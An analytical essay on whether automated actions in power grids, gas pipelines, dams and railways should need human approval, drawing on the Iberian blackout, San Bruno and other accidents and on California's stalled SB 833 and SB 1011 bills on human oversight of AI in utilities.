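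At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E says operators could not connect the rest because manual switching took too long. They had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large trip.

The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute stretch, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two settings on a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace, they could have reconnected only two reactors in the time they had before the Granada transformer tripped.

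The reactors were operated manually, so the delay included deciding which ones to connect and commanding each one. Software that proposed connecting all the idle reactors near the problem might have been just fast enough with a person approving the proposal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software needed 15 seconds to detect the voltage rise, the operator 25 to notice and approve the proposal, and the switches 5 to close, for a total of 45 seconds. That leaves almost no time for doubt. Voltages had been unusually variable since about nine o'clock, so the operator would also have had to realise within seconds that this rise was different from the earlier ones. An experienced operator might manage this once, but grid companies should not rely on it.

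### How much the slow switches mattered

The panel concluded that the blackout had no single root cause. Its diagram shows manual switching of the reactors as one of several factors, along with the behaviour of wind and solar plants, weak voltage support from conventional power stations and a thin margin between permitted voltages and those at which plants disconnect. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, a commentary from Britain's energy research centre, quotes the panel as identifying "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system" as the key phenomenon. The reactors were part of that failure, but the panel's diagram does not show how large a part.

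There is some evidence that automatic switches for the reactors could have prevented the cascade. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have done so, and 42 percent of the reactor capacity was idle. But simulating larger reserves is different from simulating automatic switches with realistic settings that connect particular reactors in particular places.

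Operators had disconnected some of the idle reactors minutes earlier, because the voltage dipped during the swings. An automatic scheme responding to voltage could well have disconnected them too. It would have prevented the blackout only by reconnecting them quickly enough, and with a badly chosen voltage threshold it could be as late as a person. At 12:32 the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was below 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435, which was also the highest voltage at which some plants had to stay connected. A controller set to act at 435 would therefore have acted just as power stations began to disconnect, while one set to 420, the limit in Portugal, would have acted earlier.

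Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, argued instead that its reactors had worked correctly. It said that fixed devices of this kind cannot make up for power stations that do not continuously adjust their reactive power as the rules require. Bialek's explanation supports the technical point, because a reactor is either connected or not and can therefore change the voltage only in steps. The panel also found that several large conventional generators had met their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time.

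All of these parties have something at stake. Two Spanish generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review and supplied data for it, which EPRI used alongside the earlier factual report. The review is critical of how the grid company switched its equipment and much less critical of generators. Red Eléctrica had one expert on the panel and the Spanish regulator had three, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, although the panel's leaders came from Austria and Hungary. When the final report came out, the company said that "Red Eléctrica did not fail", as quoted in Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The parties do agree that hand-switched reactors could not control a voltage that was changing this fast, which makes this the most solid finding.

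According to EPRI, even quick manual switching can be dangerous. Control rooms use software to calculate what would happen if a line or power station failed, but it typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. An operator who makes 24 changes in ten minutes may be relying on results that no longer match the grid. Operators normally pause between switching actions to check the effect. On 28 April they gave up some of that checking to act faster, but they were still far too slow.

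### Decisions that operators had hours to make

Human judgement was of little use once the voltage was rising out of control, but earlier in the day it could have helped much more. At about 10:30, high voltage caused a large customer on the transmission grid to disconnect. EPRI says that grid operators around the world typically respond to signs like these by starting generators that can steady the voltage, usually hydroelectric ones, and that the Spanish operators did not do this.

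Money may have been one reason. EPRI listened to recordings, supplied by Endesa, of calls between the transmission operators and the local network's control room. The operators knew that the south was short of plants able to control voltage, and they mentioned the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to ignore it. According to Red Eléctrica's own report, which EPRI cites, operators took emergency measures in order of competitiveness rather than effectiveness. The recordings come from one side of a dispute, so they should be treated with some caution. If this account is right, though, cost pressure influenced which plants were run, hours before anyone needed to operate a reactor.

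The operators asked for one more power station, but it could not connect before the blackout. Starting a power station takes long enough that a human check adds little delay, and early enough in the day a manager could have joined the discussion. The reactors, however, needed a control that acts within seconds.

Automatic protection caused the cascade in Spain, so too little automation can't be the whole explanation. Devices at power plants measured high voltage and disconnected the plants without human confirmation, as owners usually want, because this protects expensive equipment such as transformers. Some devices acted at voltages that the rules required them to tolerate, and others had no delay to let a brief spike pass. Automatic load shedding then worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. EPRI notes that shedding load can make high voltage worse, and Bialek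 explains that this happens because disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

Operators had also set a direct-current link to France to send a constant amount of power, which helped counter the swings. When Spanish plants began to trip, the link kept exporting power that Spain could no longer spare, and nobody had time to change the setting back before the link disconnected at 12:33:24.

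### Whether to automate the reactors

Accounts of the panel's advice differ. According to Power Magazine, the panel said grid operators should control shunt reactors automatically instead of manually. According to Enlit, it recommended only a detailed analysis of how the reactors are controlled, and considering a common European approach where appropriate. The list of main recommendations that ENTSO-E presented to the press covers voltage ranges and generator behaviour but not the reactors. The recommendations are voluntary. It seems safest to read them as strong support for looking at automation and weaker support for requiring it everywhere.

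EPRI reports that France's grid company switches about half of its reactors and similar devices automatically. The main risk is that several controllers respond to the same high voltage and together connect too many reactors. This pulls the voltage too low, and the controllers then disconnect them all again. Engineers can avoid this by choosing the size and location of the devices carefully and by giving the controllers different delays.

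Spain has made other changes first. A new voltage-control procedure, approved in June 2025, lets wind and solar plants help regulate the voltage. In July the government approved more reactors, along with synchronous compensators, which are spinning machines that adjust reactive power smoothly. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by the Spanish regulator CNMC, says that the way these devices operate should suit a grid whose voltage varies quickly, subject to a prior cost-benefit analysis. In September 2025, five months after the blackout, Red Eléctrica warned the regulator of new rapid swings in voltage, and the regulator agreed to temporary rules that make plants change their output more gradually.

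### Ninety-five minutes to close a gas pipeline

On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas transmission pipeline broke under a residential street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 houses. The NTSB published its investigation in 2011.

The pipe ruptured at 6:11 p.m., and low-pressure alarms reached the control room within minutes. The control room could not operate the valves on either side of the break, so someone had to drive to them and turn them by hand. PG&E's mechanics closed the upstream valve at about 7:30 and finished isolating the break at about 7:46, 95 minutes after the explosion. The NTSB called that time excessive. It found that PG&E lacked a detailed procedure for an emergency of this size, and that automatic or remotely controlled valves would have stopped the gas much sooner.

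An automatic shutoff valve closes by itself when the pressure drops sharply. A remotely controlled valve closes when someone in the control room sends a command, so a person still makes the decision but nobody has to drive to the valve. If controllers needed 15 minutes to be sure of a rupture and close the valves, remote control would have saved 80 of the 95 minutes. Automatic valves might have saved about another 10. Most of the gain comes from not sending a truck, as with the grid switches that NSTAR first operated with a person validating each plan.

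The extra minutes can matter, because firefighters can do little about burning houses next to a jet of burning gas. But the gas industry has a serious objection to valves that close automatically. Pipeline pressure can also drop without a rupture, for example when a compressor fails or when everybody turns on the heating on a cold morning. If a valve closes then, thousands of homes can lose gas in winter. The U.S. Government Accountability Office described this risk in a 2013 report on how pipeline companies respond to accidents.

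If a company has 200 automatic valves and each closes by mistake once in 100 years, it will have two false closures a year. If a serious rupture happens once in 20 years, there will be 40 false closures for each rupture. Whether that is acceptable depends on the season and on how many homes have no other supply. In a network with several supply routes, a false closure may go almost unnoticed, and the case for automatic valves is good. On a single line into a cold town, I expect remote control to be better if the control room has enough staff to respond at night.

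In a 2006 memorandum that the NTSB discusses, PG&E argued, less convincingly, that faster valves would do little for safety because most of the damage from a rupture happens in the first 30 seconds. That may be true for the people closest to the blast, but it is hard to apply to a neighbourhood that burned for an hour and a half.

California passed a law in 2011 requiring automatic or remotely controlled valves on many gas transmission lines in populated areas and across active earthquake faults. A federal rule did not follow until 2022. It applies to most large gas transmission lines that are new or entirely replaced, and requires companies to use either type of valve and close it within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. That limit doesn't cover the time taken to identify the rupture, which can be a good part of the delay in an accident like San Bruno's.

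### A dam gate and a broken power line

In the North Vancouver and Maui accidents, by contrast, equipment moved or a line became live again when it should not have.

On 1 October 2020 a spillway gate at the Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver opened during maintenance and sent a surge of water down the Capilano River, where people were fishing. A father and son died. Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that owns the dam, blamed the accident mainly on human error in programming the gate's control system. There were no sirens downstream at the time, and the authority has since installed a warning system with sirens and lights.

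Requiring a person to approve the opening might have helped, but only if the approval did not depend on the same faulty program. A control system that opens a gate when nobody intends it to could also skip a confirmation box. A separate device that limits how far the gate can move in one step would protect people on the river even if the main program was wrong. For a deliberate release, a person checking a camera would be a useful addition to the sirens.

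In the early morning of 8 August 2023, strong winds broke power lines in Lahaina, on Maui. Maui's fire department, working with the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, concluded in October 2024 that current returned to the broken lines and set fire to the vegetation below at about 6:35 a.m. Firefighters believed they had put the fire out, but it flared up again shortly before 3 p.m., burned down most of the town and killed 102 people.

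The fire risk is much the same whether a recloser or a control-room operator restores current to a broken line. Both can detect that a breaker has opened, but neither can detect a wire lying in dry grass. A company could therefore require and record an operator's approval every time and still start a fire. The line needs a patrol, because someone who walks or drives along it can see the break. Hawaiian Electric later changed its settings in areas at risk of fire. A line that trips there now stays off until a crew has inspected it, much as PG&E's lines do in the fire season.

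These two accidents therefore support the case for independent information more than the case for human approval in general. The dam needed a safeguard outside the gate's program, and someone needed to look at the power line.

### The automatic protection that caused delays

If pressure to avoid delay weakens human checks, it might also weaken automatic checks that cause delays. The Santiago de Compostela derailment is a test of that idea.

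On the evening of 24 July 2013 a passenger train entered a curve just outside Santiago, in north-western Spain, at about 179 kilometres an hour. The limit was 80. The train derailed and 80 people died. The driver had been on the telephone with the conductor, lost track of where he was and braked too late.

The train carried ETCS, which can brake a train that is going too fast. Renfe, the state train company, had stopped using it on trains of this type in mid-2012, soon after they entered service on the line, because faults were causing delays. The trains ran on an older Spanish system that did not make them slow down for that curve, so the driver was the only protection.

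In this case, a company under pressure removed the automatic brake and relied on the driver. When such a brake stops trains unnecessarily, the delays show up in the punctuality figures, just as the effect of requiring an operator's approval shows up in outage statistics. But the dangerous approach to the curve caused no harm until a driver was distracted.

The trackside part of ETCS ended a few kilometres before the curve, and people still dispute whether the system would have slowed the train if it had been switched on. So although the derailment shows that a railway will give up an automatic protection that causes delay, it does not prove that this decision caused the deaths.

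The Spanish investigators' 2014 report focused on the driver's speed. Two years later the European Union's railway agency criticised the investigation for a lack of independence and for paying too little attention to underlying causes. Soon after the accident, the railway had installed beacons that make trains slow down before the curve, a cheap fix that did not require ETCS.

Operators do not always remove safeguards under pressure. PG&E kept its fast-tripping settings and patrols despite complaints about outages. It had recently experienced enormous, expensive fires of the kind these measures were meant to prevent, whereas no such accident had yet happened on the line in Santiago. That difference may explain the outcomes better than whether the safeguard was human or automatic, though two cases are far too few to establish this.

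### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write accident reports only after an accident, so they don't examine cases in which an approval prevented one or a relay worked as intended.

This can make a good confirmation layer look useless. For example, a system might make 100,000 proposals, 200 of them wrong, and one wrong action in ten might cause a serious accident. Without approval, there would be 20 accidents. Operators might catch 60 percent of the wrong proposals, but their delays might cause 5 other accidents.

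| | Operators catch 60% | Operators catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents without approval | 20 | 20 |
| Accidents prevented by operators | 12 | 4 |
| Accidents after a wrong approval | 8 | 16 |
| Accidents caused by delay | 5 | 5 |
| Total with approval | 13 | 21 |

Approval prevents a third of the accidents in the first case and makes matters slightly worse in the second. Yet someone who reads only the accident reports gets the same impression of both, because every report describes an operator who wrongly approved an action or answered too late. The two cases differ in how many accidents approval prevented, which no accident report includes.

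Few people outside the industry hear about the successes of automatic controls either. EPRI describes a fault in Sweden in 2022 that lasted seven seconds, an extremely long time for a high-voltage grid. Automatic controllers helped to prevent a collapse by switching 35 reactors and similar devices in quick succession. Even a well-known success can look like a failure. The public remembers the power cut in Great Britain on 9 August 2019 for its stranded trains, but after the sudden loss of several generators, relays saved the rest of the grid by cutting off about a million customers within seconds.

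Investigators also know that a blackout followed at 12:33, so the rise in voltage in Spain at 12:32 looks to them like an obvious emergency. The operators had seen large swings all morning, and EPRI says that voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits in the past. People get used to warnings that lead to nothing, which engineers call the normalisation of deviance. EPRI treats this as a failing, and it may have been one here, but to judge that we would need to know how many similar mornings passed without a blackout.

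Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineer at the University of León, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple factors* that the panel could not get data on why some generators tripped before the blackout, because their owners said they did not record such events. Red Eléctrica and the generators can still dispute what happened in that minute, partly because these records are missing.

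Recommendations made after an accident tend to address the most recent failure. After Ohio and San Bruno, investigators wanted automatic equipment to act sooner. After Lahaina, the utility required a person to check its lines before they were re-energized. Each change makes sense given the accident that led to it, but it also makes the opposite mistake more likely. Investigators may miss that risk because, for example, a gas explosion gives them no cases of valves closing by mistake to count.

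Companies and regulators can collect the missing numbers. NERC already does so for protective relays. Utilities must review every relay operation on the high-voltage grid and report the wrong ones, including those that hurt nobody. In recent years roughly 7 percent have been wrong, and most of these were unnecessary trips. The panel on the Iberian blackout similarly proposed that grid companies check every unexpected disconnection of a power plant in normal operation, to find badly set devices before they contribute to a cascade. Nothing comparable seems to exist for human approvals. A register of refused proposals that notes whether each refusal was right would be a start, and the gas companies could publish how often their automatic valves close by mistake.

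## What operators, unions and lawmakers say about mandatory approval

In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter (2000) surveyed 206 airline pilots on whether automation should wait for their consent, act unless they vetoed it, or act entirely on its own. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards a veto when they were short of time or had a lot to do, or when the task mattered little.

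It makes sense to let the machine act without approval on minor tasks, where a mistake does little harm, and when nobody could answer in time. A heavy workload is a more doubtful reason. Letting the machine act unless the pilot vetoes the action spares a busy pilot from answering a request, but a busy pilot is also more likely to miss an action he should have stopped.

About 161 of the pilots (78.2 percent) said that automation had surprised them. Many also said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Olson later cited a study in which more than 75 percent of the problems pilots reported with overriding came from reprogramming the automation, not from taking manual control. A grid operator could have the same trouble with FLISR, since pressing the abort button is simple but getting the software to carry out a different plan may not be.

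A preference for consent is weak evidence that consent is safer. Pilots in the later experiment could refuse and still missed many conflicts, and they have a professional interest in keeping their authority. But they also have a good reason to want that authority. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The copilot had accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway, and the crew kept trying to land. Pushing on the control stick did not override the autopilot. Olson describes a "double bind" in which a pilot is responsible for the flight but lacks the authority to take every action it may need.

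### California's bill for state agencies

In February 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 833. It would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and review and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. McNerney's office said in *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI* that it would be the first such law in the United States. The Senate passed it 37–0 in June, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025).

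The bill applied only to state agencies, so it left out PG&E and the other private and municipal utilities. It probably also left out the state's main grid operator, a nonprofit corporation. It would have applied to the transport department, Caltrans, and to the Department of Water Resources, which runs dams and large pumping plants. Its definitions covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI, so some conventional automation might have needed approval.

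In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) approved the bill 15–0, with amendments that added a large exception. If an agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead.

Mandatory approval needed some exception. Caltrans has tried AI-powered traffic signals that adjust their timing to current traffic. If 100 junctions each proposed a change every 90 seconds, Caltrans would have 4,000 proposals an hour to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take 33 people doing nothing else.

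But the bill's wording was too loose. It did not define "substantially disruptive" or say how often reviews had to take place, and the agency's own employees would have decided when the exception applied. A backlog of unanswered requests, like Waymo's during the San Francisco blackout, is disruptive almost by definition, so an agency could have dropped the consent requirement because it had too few staff to respond to requests. The public would have had trouble finding out, because the bill exempted the summaries of the agencies' annual assessments from disclosure.

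A state survey shows how much can depend on how an agency classifies its own systems. The Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said no. The survey's definition covered decisions on matters such as housing, education and credit, so an agency could honestly leave out automation at a pumping plant. The committee still found the answers hard to reconcile with the state's wide use of AI.

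Two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, supported the bill. Oakland Privacy wrote that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". Technology companies, led by the trade group TechNet, opposed it mainly because an earlier version required agencies to report incidents, which the companies thought could expose trade secrets. McNerney agreed to remove that requirement.

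The remaining difficulty was cost. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated that the total for state agencies could reach tens of millions of dollars a year. The Department of Technology expected to spend $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year afterwards, mostly on training and tracking. The Office of Emergency Services wanted six new staff, at $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards. The state fire service said that people already oversaw its AI tools, but it could not say how much this oversight cost.

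On 20 August 2025 the appropriations committee put SB 833 on its suspense file, where it holds expensive bills while it decides which can proceed. It postponed the next hearing, set for 29 August, and LegiScan shows no action after that. No member had voted against the bill in either house. Cost is the most likely reason it stalled, although the record does not give a reason.

### California's bill for utilities

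McNerney tried again in February 2026, this time with private and municipal utilities, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. SB 1011 changed a great deal in three months:

| Version | Systems covered | Actions that needed human approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Automated decision systems, with or without AI | Every output of a high-risk system |
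| 22 April | AI models | Those named in future state standards, including any that could foreseeably cause injury or an outage |
| 18 May | AI models | Those named in future state standards, which had to cover AI that is high-risk, safety-sensitive or has a material effect on operations |

The February version banned high-risk systems from acting independently. Its list of high-risk functions included switching, fault isolation, circuit reconfiguration and load transfers, which is close to a definition of FLISR. That version would therefore have outlawed automatic mode in California. It also required a licensed engineer to approve any output that amounted to an engineering decision, and required utilities to run each system for 18 months with a person approving every change before they could rely on it.

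Staff of the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) concluded that the bill's definition of high-risk systems would also cover reclosers, automatic gas shutoff valves, wildfire models and SCADA. They warned that the approval rule might stop utilities from using equipment that prevents injuries and fires. They pointed out that the bill did not exempt systems already in service, so those systems might have to go through the 18-month trial.

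McNerney could have countered that the definition excluded reclosers. It covered only systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decision-making", and a recloser arguably replaces no one's discretion, since no operator ever decided in half a second whether to cut off a line. But a utility's lawyers would probably not risk a violation on that argument. If the committee was right about gas valves, a valve meant to close before an earthquake's damaging waves arrived would have stayed open until someone approved closing it.

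The committee passed the bill 13–3 after McNerney agreed to rewrite it. The new version dropped automated decision systems and covered AI models, which it defined as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. It would have required the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private utilities, to adopt standards by 1 January 2028, and municipal utilities to adopt consistent policies of their own.

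The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) passed this version 7–2. It set four conditions for the staff who approve an AI model's output:

- They have expertise in the area the model affects.
- They get enough information, time and data to evaluate the output.
- They can reject, change or postpone it without suffering for it.
- No workflow, performance target or pressure from operations makes rejection impractical.

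Utilities would also have had to show that they employed enough reviewers to keep approval from becoming a formality. These four conditions address most of the ways a company can weaken human confirmation while formally keeping it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) does not mention them in its summary of the May version, though the bill may still have included them. The summary does list a requirement that the CPUC decide where human review belongs when a utility deploys an AI model.

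The appropriations committee passed the bill 5–2. On 28 May, just before the deadline for Senate bills to reach the Assembly, McNerney had SB 1011 moved to the inactive file. This is a list of bills whose authors have put off the final vote. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records his request but no reason. The full Senate never voted on the bill. California's two-year session ended at the start of September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026). Neither SB 833 nor SB 1011 appears to have moved again before then, so both almost certainly lapsed.

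Another of McNerney's bills, SB 947, did much better. It would require a person to review the case independently before an employer fires or disciplines someone largely on an automated system's recommendation. The Senate passed it 29–9, according to EIN Presswire's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, and Mondaq's *Legislation Limits AI Use In California Workplace Decisions* reports that it then cleared the Assembly and went to Governor Gavin Newsom. Politics may explain much of the difference in outcome, but approval is also easier to require for a dismissal because delaying one by a day does little harm.

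### Montana's opposite approach

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, mainly limits the government's power to regulate computing. If a state restriction on the lawful private use of computers infringes fundamental rights to property or free expression, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

The original bill would also have required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to people within a reasonable time. The enacted text seems to omit this requirement. It instead requires a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Summaries that list a shutdown requirement in the act appear to describe the earlier version.

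The original duty would have guaranteed an override, which is weaker than the consent requirement California considered but still useful once something has gone wrong. A risk management policy may include an override, a consent requirement or neither. The act might also affect any future approval rule in Montana. A court could well accept a rule requiring approval before an AI system re-energises a line under repair, but a requirement as broad as the one in SB 1011's first version would be hard to call narrowly tailored.

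### AI in control rooms now

California's utilities used little of the AI that the later versions of SB 1011 were meant to control. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant uses generative AI to search its documents for regulatory filings, and other companies use AI to watch camera feeds for fires and to find equipment likely to start one. The office says that early results are good, but that it is unclear whether the CPUC knows which models each utility uses. The bill's disclosure requirement was therefore probably its most useful part in the short term.

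In 2025, the California Assembly's privacy committee reported that the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, had begun using machine learning in real-time operations to forecast demand, wind and solar output, and congestion. The operator was also about to become the first grid operator in North America to use AI to manage outages.

An operator who approves a plan based on a forecast may have no independent way to check the forecast. If the model predicts that a line will be lightly loaded at six o'clock and the operator moves customers onto it, the operator has approved the switching, but its safety depended on the forecast. A forecast seems to need no approval because it doesn't switch anything itself, but limiting AI to advice works well only if operators can compare the advice with something else.

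NERC's mandatory standards seem to contain no approval rule specific to AI. Under the existing rules, an operator who follows bad advice from a model remains responsible for the result. This is close to Olson's double bind if the operator has no practical way to judge the advice.

### What the unions want

The unions that sponsored SB 1011 included the California Federation of Labor Unions, three locals of the Utility Workers Union of America, and a union of engineers and scientists. The federation told the Senate privacy committee that AI can produce false output in unfamiliar conditions, and that even small errors in maps, records or control recommendations can "cascade into serious reliability or safety events".

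Their point about maps and records matters because FLISR's safety checks cannot catch an error in the network model that the checks use. A person can check changes to that model without delaying any customer's power restoration.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of an AI system's map changes is wrong, that a reviewer catches half of the errors, and that 1 in 100 of those caught would have led to a switching mistake costing 480,000 customer minutes. Each review then saves

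0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 480,000 = 24 customer minutes

on average, in return for perhaps two minutes of an employee's time. With these invented figures, reviewing map changes is a much better bargain than reviewing FLISR's plans during an outage.

The unions also said openly that they wanted to protect jobs. The February version of the bill required 180 days' notice before a utility introduced a system that affected workers' duties or staffing. It also barred utilities from deploying high-risk systems that led to layoffs among engineering, mapping and technical staff until the utilities had exhausted retraining and redeployment. McNerney gave protection from "widespread job displacement" as a reason for the bill.

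The safety argument can still be right despite this interest, because cutting the number of people who can approve actions is one of the easiest ways to weaken human confirmation. A staffing rule can therefore protect both customers and workers. But a utility could also save jobs without making anyone safer, by keeping ten people busy approving harmless outputs. The April version tied job protection to employees needed for safe, affordable and reliable service, which is a better test than whether a new system leads to layoffs.

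The bill's opponents included San Diego Gas & Electric, Southern California Gas, several municipal utilities and their associations, and the California Chamber of Commerce. The utilities also had an interest in the outcome, because automation can lower their costs and improve the outage figures regulators use to judge them. The state board that licenses engineers opposed the bill too, even though the first version gave licensed engineers a lot of authority. The committees' lists of supporters and opponents don't include PG&E or Southern California Edison.

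### Testing the objections

There are four arguments against mandatory approval: approval is too slow, a rule would cover old and proven automation, the rule would cost too much, and human approvers add little. In California, opponents and legislative staff relied on the first three. The fourth comes mostly from the experiments, and no utility on the record in California seems to have made it.

**Approval is too slow.** This is true of reclosers, earthquake valves and the real-time electricity market, which sends instructions to generators every five minutes. If each instruction counted as an output, a utility with 20 generators would have to approve 5,760 a day, or one every 15 seconds. But this does not justify a general exemption, because the February list also included changes to maps and equipment registers, and the order in which crews clear vegetation, all of which can wait hours or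 days.

A better bill could exempt an action if the utility used measured response times to show the regulator, before any emergency, that there was too little time for a person to approve it. This would avoid the main weakness of SB 833's exception. The exemption would not cover an ordinary FLISR plan, because there is time to approve one, but under the figures assumed in the delay calculation, approval harms customers more than it helps them. No wording of the bill could remove that harm, so lawmakers would have to decide whether they wanted approval anyway.

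**Critics say the rule covers old automation.** The California Municipal Utilities Association called the first version a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems and said the bill exempted spam filters but not reclosers. McNerney largely addressed this objection by limiting the bill to AI models. The Chamber of Commerce said the new definition was still broad enough to cover outage management software and power plant controls that utilities had used for decades.

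An explicit exemption for fixed-logic devices would answer most of that. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, for example, says the Act should not cover systems that only execute rules defined by people. The exemption should depend on whether people wrote the device's rules and an engineer can read them. Exempting every device that always gives the same output for the same input would be too broad, because a neural network that has stopped learning can do that too. The exemption should also lapse if a learned model supplies the settings, for instance if a neural network chooses the overload limit that a conventional FLISR program applies.

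However, older automation can also be dangerous. A conventional control program opened the dam gate in North Vancouver, and a conventional recloser can put current back into a wire lying in dry grass. Exempting all fixed-logic devices would make an AI bill workable but would leave those dangers to other rules, such as PG&E's line patrols.

**Approval costs too much.** The Senate's appropriations committee expected the CPUC to spend somewhat less than $1 million a year under SB 1011, or under eight cents for each California household. It did not estimate what utilities would spend, which depends heavily on who is allowed to approve actions.

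The four minutes an existing operator spends on a plan cost the utility about $7 in wages and benefits. If the law required a licensed engineer at all hours, the utility would need about five new employees to fill one post, at perhaps $1 million a year. For 200 plans a year, that is $5,000 per plan. The utility would avoid most of this expense if certified operators could approve switching and engineers were required only for design changes.

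Lawmakers could also have made the trial cheaper and more informative, and should have required a number of decisions and a range of conditions instead of 18 months. A utility with 200 plans a year would see 300 in 18 months. If all 300 were sound, it could be about 95 percent confident only that the system got fewer than 1 in 100 plans wrong. A system that made 300 decisions a day would reach that number on its first day, although one day would not include a storm.

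The Southern California Public Power Authority objected that the bill would make municipal utilities write an AI policy even if they used no AI, which a one-sentence exemption could fix. It also objected that the bill would extend the CPUC's influence to utilities that answer to local elected officials. This second objection is about who should govern those utilities, so no change to the approval rule would resolve it.

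Lawmakers can also penalize mistakes and let utilities decide how to avoid them. In the last week of the 2026 session, California's legislature nearly approved a deal that would have denied bonuses to utility chief executives in years when their companies started fatal fires. The deal collapsed hours before the vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A law imposing such a penalty wouldn't have to define "AI" or "approval". But fatal fires are rare, so the penalty may influence managers less than the outage figures they see every month.

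The experiments support the premise that people add little by confirming automated actions, and merely requiring a signature would not change that. Olson reports that people under time pressure use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy. People also monitor poorly when they have too little to do. A law that sends operators every output, as SB 1011 first did, could leave them bored on quiet days and rushed during storms.

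The four conditions in the April version are the best answer any of the bills offered, because they concern the quality of the human check. They might also have limited the pressure from outage statistics. For example, if a utility rewarded operators for restoring power within five minutes, the CPUC could have asked whether the reward made it impractical to reject a plan.

Reviewers were entitled to sufficient information, but not explicitly to information from a source independent of the model. The conditions also didn't require any test of whether reviewers caught mistakes. An approval log alone cannot show this, since 10,000 approvals without a rejection could mean that the model was excellent or that nobody was checking. Training tests with planted errors could show it, but someone would have to decide how many errors reviewers must catch, and the legislature's analyses of SB 1011 give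 no figure.
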